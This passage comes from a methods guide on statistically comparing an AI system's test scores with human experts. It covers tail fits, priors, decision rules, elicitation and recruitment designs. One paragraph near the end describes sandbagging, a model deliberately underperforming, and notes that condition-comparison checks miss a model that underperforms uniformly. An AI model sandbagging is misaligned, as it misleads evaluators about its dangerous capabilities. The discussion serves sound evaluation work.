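Step 4 requires choosing a new threshold thousands of times, which is impractical by eye. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* provides an automatic rule and repeats it within a double bootstrap. In its simulations, intervals that treated the threshold as known contained the true value considerably less often than they should have, while the double bootstrap came close to the intended rate. In small samples, the estimate can depend heavily on the threshold. For 154 measurements of the River Nidd, low thresholds give a ξ of about 0.5 and high ones about −0.5.

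An expert's score varies by luck from one attempt to the next, and evaluators need to treat this variation separately because every observed score already includes it. They can leave it in if the claim is about what would happen if everyone took the test once, but a claim about ability requires removing it, which takes repeated attempts.

A rough error budget helps an evaluator decide whether to spend money on more AI runs or more experts. In the 200-expert example, suppose 105 is the AI's average over its runs, with a standard error of 3 points. The standard error of the one-in-10,000 level was about 7.5 points, so the gap between them has a standard error of √(3² + 7.5²), or about 8.1. Running the AI enough times to eliminate the error in its average would reduce this only to 7.5, while testing another 200 experts would reduce it to about 6.1. These figures are useful for planning but not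 for the final interval, because that interval is lopsided.

### A hierarchical model with a stated prior

Resampling works poorly with two or three experts per task. A hierarchical Bayesian model works better because it separately estimates how attempts vary around an expert's ability and how experts vary around the profession's average. An expert who answered only two questions gets an estimate close to the group's average, while the estimate for one who answered 30 depends mostly on their own answers. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models, intended partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

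*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with two simulated models and three sets of questions, one of them small. The models' true accuracies differed, but the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from −0.059 to 0.0097, which includes zero. A hierarchical model can use prior information about the tasks to reduce the noise from the small set.

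To estimate the best of N, the evaluator models the upper tail of expert ability with a GPD, as Leonelli did for weightlifters, and states a prior for ξ. *Reparameterization of extreme value framework for improved Bayesian workflow* (2022) notes that ξ lies between −1/2 and 1/2 in the vast majority of data sets, and favours priors that penalise values far from zero. Leonelli's prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, cut off at −1.5 and 0.4. It gives a 55 percent chance that the tail is bounded.

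The choice of prior matters for the 200 experts. With the narrower prior considered earlier (mean −0.1, standard deviation 0.1), the chance that nobody in the profession would outscore the AI is about 41 percent. With Leonelli's prior, it is about 53 percent. Both figures average over ξ and the AI's error, but they are approximate because they treat the mean excess as exact and the information about ξ as a bell curve. Even so, they are far below the 94 percent from treating the fitted curve as certain.

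Bousquet and Keller (2017), in *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values*, suggest building priors that act like the results of an imaginary sample, which also makes it easy to see how much a prior contributes. By the standard-error formula for ξ, the narrower prior carries as much information as about 80 exceedances, twice the 40 real ones, while Leonelli's carries as much as about 11. An evaluator who reports 41 percent should therefore say that the figure depends more on the prior than on the experts' results. Leonelli had far more data, and widening his priors moved the median ceilings by at most 1.1 kilograms.

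### What to show as scenarios

An interval calculated from the scores cannot account for errors that the scores contain no information about. An evaluator could put a prior on the size of the profession, but the resulting interval would mostly reflect a guess. Showing the answer under several assumed sizes is clearer.

Two of these scenarios need almost no calculation. The expected number of people above the AI is proportional to the number of serious contenders, so doubling the contenders doubles the expected number. Each known leader who declined to take part adds at most one person, so 15 absent prizewinners would add at most 15 to the estimate for everyone else.

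The claim should also state the scale of measurement and the test conditions. Fitting marks can give a different answer from fitting their logarithms. An evaluator who gave experts four hours can't calculate how they would have done with eight, and should either retest some of them with eight hours or limit the claim to four.

### The claim for the 200 experts

The table shows how many of the 10,000 members are expected to score above the AI. The AI's score has a standard error of 3, which gives a 95 percent interval from about 99 to 111, so the columns show both ends and the midpoint. As before, a fifth of the profession scores above 70, and those members exceed 70 by an average of 6.67 points.

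| ξ | AI's true average is 99 | 105 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 3 | 0.06 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 13 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 26 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 39 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 30 | 19 |

The last row implies a best score of about 165, slightly beyond the top of the profile likelihood interval, so it is close to the worst case consistent with the data. The AI's own error matters most when ξ is near −0.2. In that row, the chance that nobody is ahead is 94 percent if the AI's true average is 105, but 4 percent if it is 99.

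The evaluator could write:

> The AI system's average score was higher than any of the 200 randomly selected experts' scores, and it is very likely above the 99.5th percentile of the profession on this test. The results do not show that it exceeds the best of the 10,000 members, because between zero and about 50 of them could be expected to score higher if everyone took the test once.

The first sentence is stronger than ranks alone would support, and it depends on the tail continuing smoothly above the best observed score. A full report should state that assumption next to the claim, along with how the evaluator recruited the experts and how much time and which tools they had.

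### The burden of proof depends on the claim

To show that an AI system is superior, the evaluator should compare a low estimate of the AI with a high estimate of the best expert. The profile likelihood interval for the best of the 10,000 runs from about 93 to 160, and the AI's margin of error is about 6 points. The AI would therefore have to average about 166 for its low estimate to reach 160.

Ruling out that the AI exceeds the best expert requires the upper end of the AI's interval to fall below the lower end of the best expert's, which would happen if the AI averaged below about 87. Comparing the ends of two intervals is stricter than necessary, and using an interval for the difference would somewhat narrow the range of scores that support neither conclusion. That range would still be wide, and 105 is well inside it.

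Ruling out superiority can be much easier than showing it, which requires a claim about everyone. An evaluator can rule it out by finding one person who reliably outscores the high estimate of the AI's performance, and doesn't need a random sample or a tail fit to do so.

For a safety decision, the relevant standard may be well below the best expert. The 300th best member of the profession scores about 83, so a developer whose policy refers to a few hundred specialists would have to show that the upper end of the AI's error range is below 83. An AI that averages 80 with the same margin of error could have a true score as high as 86, so the developer could not rule out that it meets that standard.

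Failing to show that the AI is superior is also not evidence that it is inferior. Zhou warns against the same mistake when comparing two models, since a small study may find no significant difference just because it is small. To claim that two systems are practically equal, Zhou requires the whole interval for the difference to lie inside a range fixed in advance.

Point estimates are especially unhelpful near a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a developer that becomes concerned when a model answers 25 percent of questions correctly, though nobody would seriously treat 24.9 percent as harmless and 25.1 percent as dangerous. They argue for a decision rule based on probability, such as requiring safeguards when there is more than a 10 percent chance that the model is above the threshold. The 10 percent is illustrative, and the right number depends on how bad a missed danger would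 be compared with an unnecessary safeguard.

The evaluator should choose this rule before seeing the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to say which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, whether they set those scores before the test, and what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered the interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. An easy test can provide good evidence against a capability but almost none for it. In *STREAM*'s invented example, a score below the 60 percent achieved by novices is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting, while a higher score is only weak evidence for it, so more tests are needed.

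### When the AI's score is too low

The analysis so far assumes that the AI's average is an unbiased measure of its ability. That average may be too low because the evaluator did not draw out the model's full ability, a problem known as under-elicitation. STREAM cites research in which techniques such as better tools or step-by-step reasoning each raised a model's performance enough to rival that of much larger models.

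Jaffe and Sherburn list limited elicitation among the reasons TasteVal may understate AI ability. They tested one possible improvement, making Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, which cost 53 percent more. The estimated gain in compute efficiency was a factor of 1.38, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

Under-elicitation can invalidate a claim that the AI lacks a dangerous capability, but not a claim that the AI is superior, because a better setup would only increase its lead. If the 80-point AI in the earlier example would gain 10 points from better tools, its true ability is 90, which is above the original interval's upper limit of 86. The evaluator can show the threshold comparison for several assumed gains and report how much effort went into elicitation.

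Rushed or badly paid experts make the AI look better than it is, while failing to get the model's best performance makes it look worse. An evaluator who claims superiority therefore needs to take particular care to get the best out of the experts, and one who claims safety needs to take the same care with the model.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. More runs don't correct for this, because they only narrow the interval around a score that is too low. Luettgau and colleagues suggest including the test conditions in the statistical model to estimate how much scores change between conditions meant to encourage sandbagging and conditions meant to prevent it. This can reveal a model that responds to the difference, but not one that underperforms equally in both, so sandbagging remains a possible scenario whenever an evaluator wants to rule out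 a capability.

### Designs that reduce extrapolation

Better statistics can do only so much with 40 high scores. An evaluator can often learn more by looking for the best people directly.

Inviting known champions can produce a higher top score than testing the same number of people at random. Suppose the scores of 10,000 members follow the earlier bell curve, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and professional reputation has a correlation of only 0.5 with scores. If the evaluator tests the 100 members with the best reputations, the highest score will be about 95 on average, compared with about 85 for 100 random members and about 98.5 for all 10,000. The evaluator would need to test about 3,000 random members to expect a top score of 95.

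The tail fit assumes random selection, so it should not include the invited experts. Their scores are more useful for checking the fit. If the fitted curve has an endpoint of 110 and a champion scores 115, the curve is wrong. Testing 100 champions would cost about $910,000 at TasteVal's average of $9,123 per attempt, assuming they accept the usual rate.

Many fields have no ranking, and some of the best people publish little. The evaluator can find them through peer nomination, by asking each of the 200 sampled experts to name a few colleagues who would do better and inviting those who get several nominations. This adds almost nothing to the cost of the original sample. But people nominate colleagues they know, which favours the well connected, so the evaluator should start from several unrelated institutions.

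**Open prizes.** A prize attracts people whom nobody thought to invite, and the evaluator pays only the winners. For example, the evaluator could publish the AI's score and offer $50,000, about what five or six TasteVal attempts cost, to the first person who beats it under supervision. An unclaimed prize is weak evidence unless strong people tried, so the evaluator has to record the number of serious attempts and the entrants' qualifications. Entrants need supervision so that they can't use AI, and each needs fresh questions.

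**Repeated attempts.** Retesting the 20 highest scorers four times each takes 80 sessions. In STREAM's invented example, experts earn $200 an hour for a test of up to eight hours, or $1,600 for a full session before bonuses. At that rate, the retests would cost about $128,000. At TasteVal's prices, they would cost about $730,000. Retests are worth the money when the claim is about ability, but they provide no information about people outside the sample.

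**Tests without a maximum score.** Jaffe and Sherburn required the best achievable score on every TasteVal task to be far beyond expert performance. On most tasks the only limit is a theoretical one set by the data, such as the smallest prediction error any method could achieve. They estimate that each task took about 30 hours to design and implement, less than many of the expert attempts took. An evaluator should do this work before recruiting anyone, because neither champions nor repeated attempts help if every attempt gets full marks.

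With a limited budget, a random sample of 59 experts and a separate group of 20 invited champions would be a good combination, costing about $126,000 at $1,600 per person. If the AI beat everyone, the random sample would support a claim about the 95th percentile, and the champions would give some evidence about the people above it. The evaluator would still have too few scores for a tail fit, so they could report that the AI beat 20 named leaders of the field, but not that it beats the field's best member.
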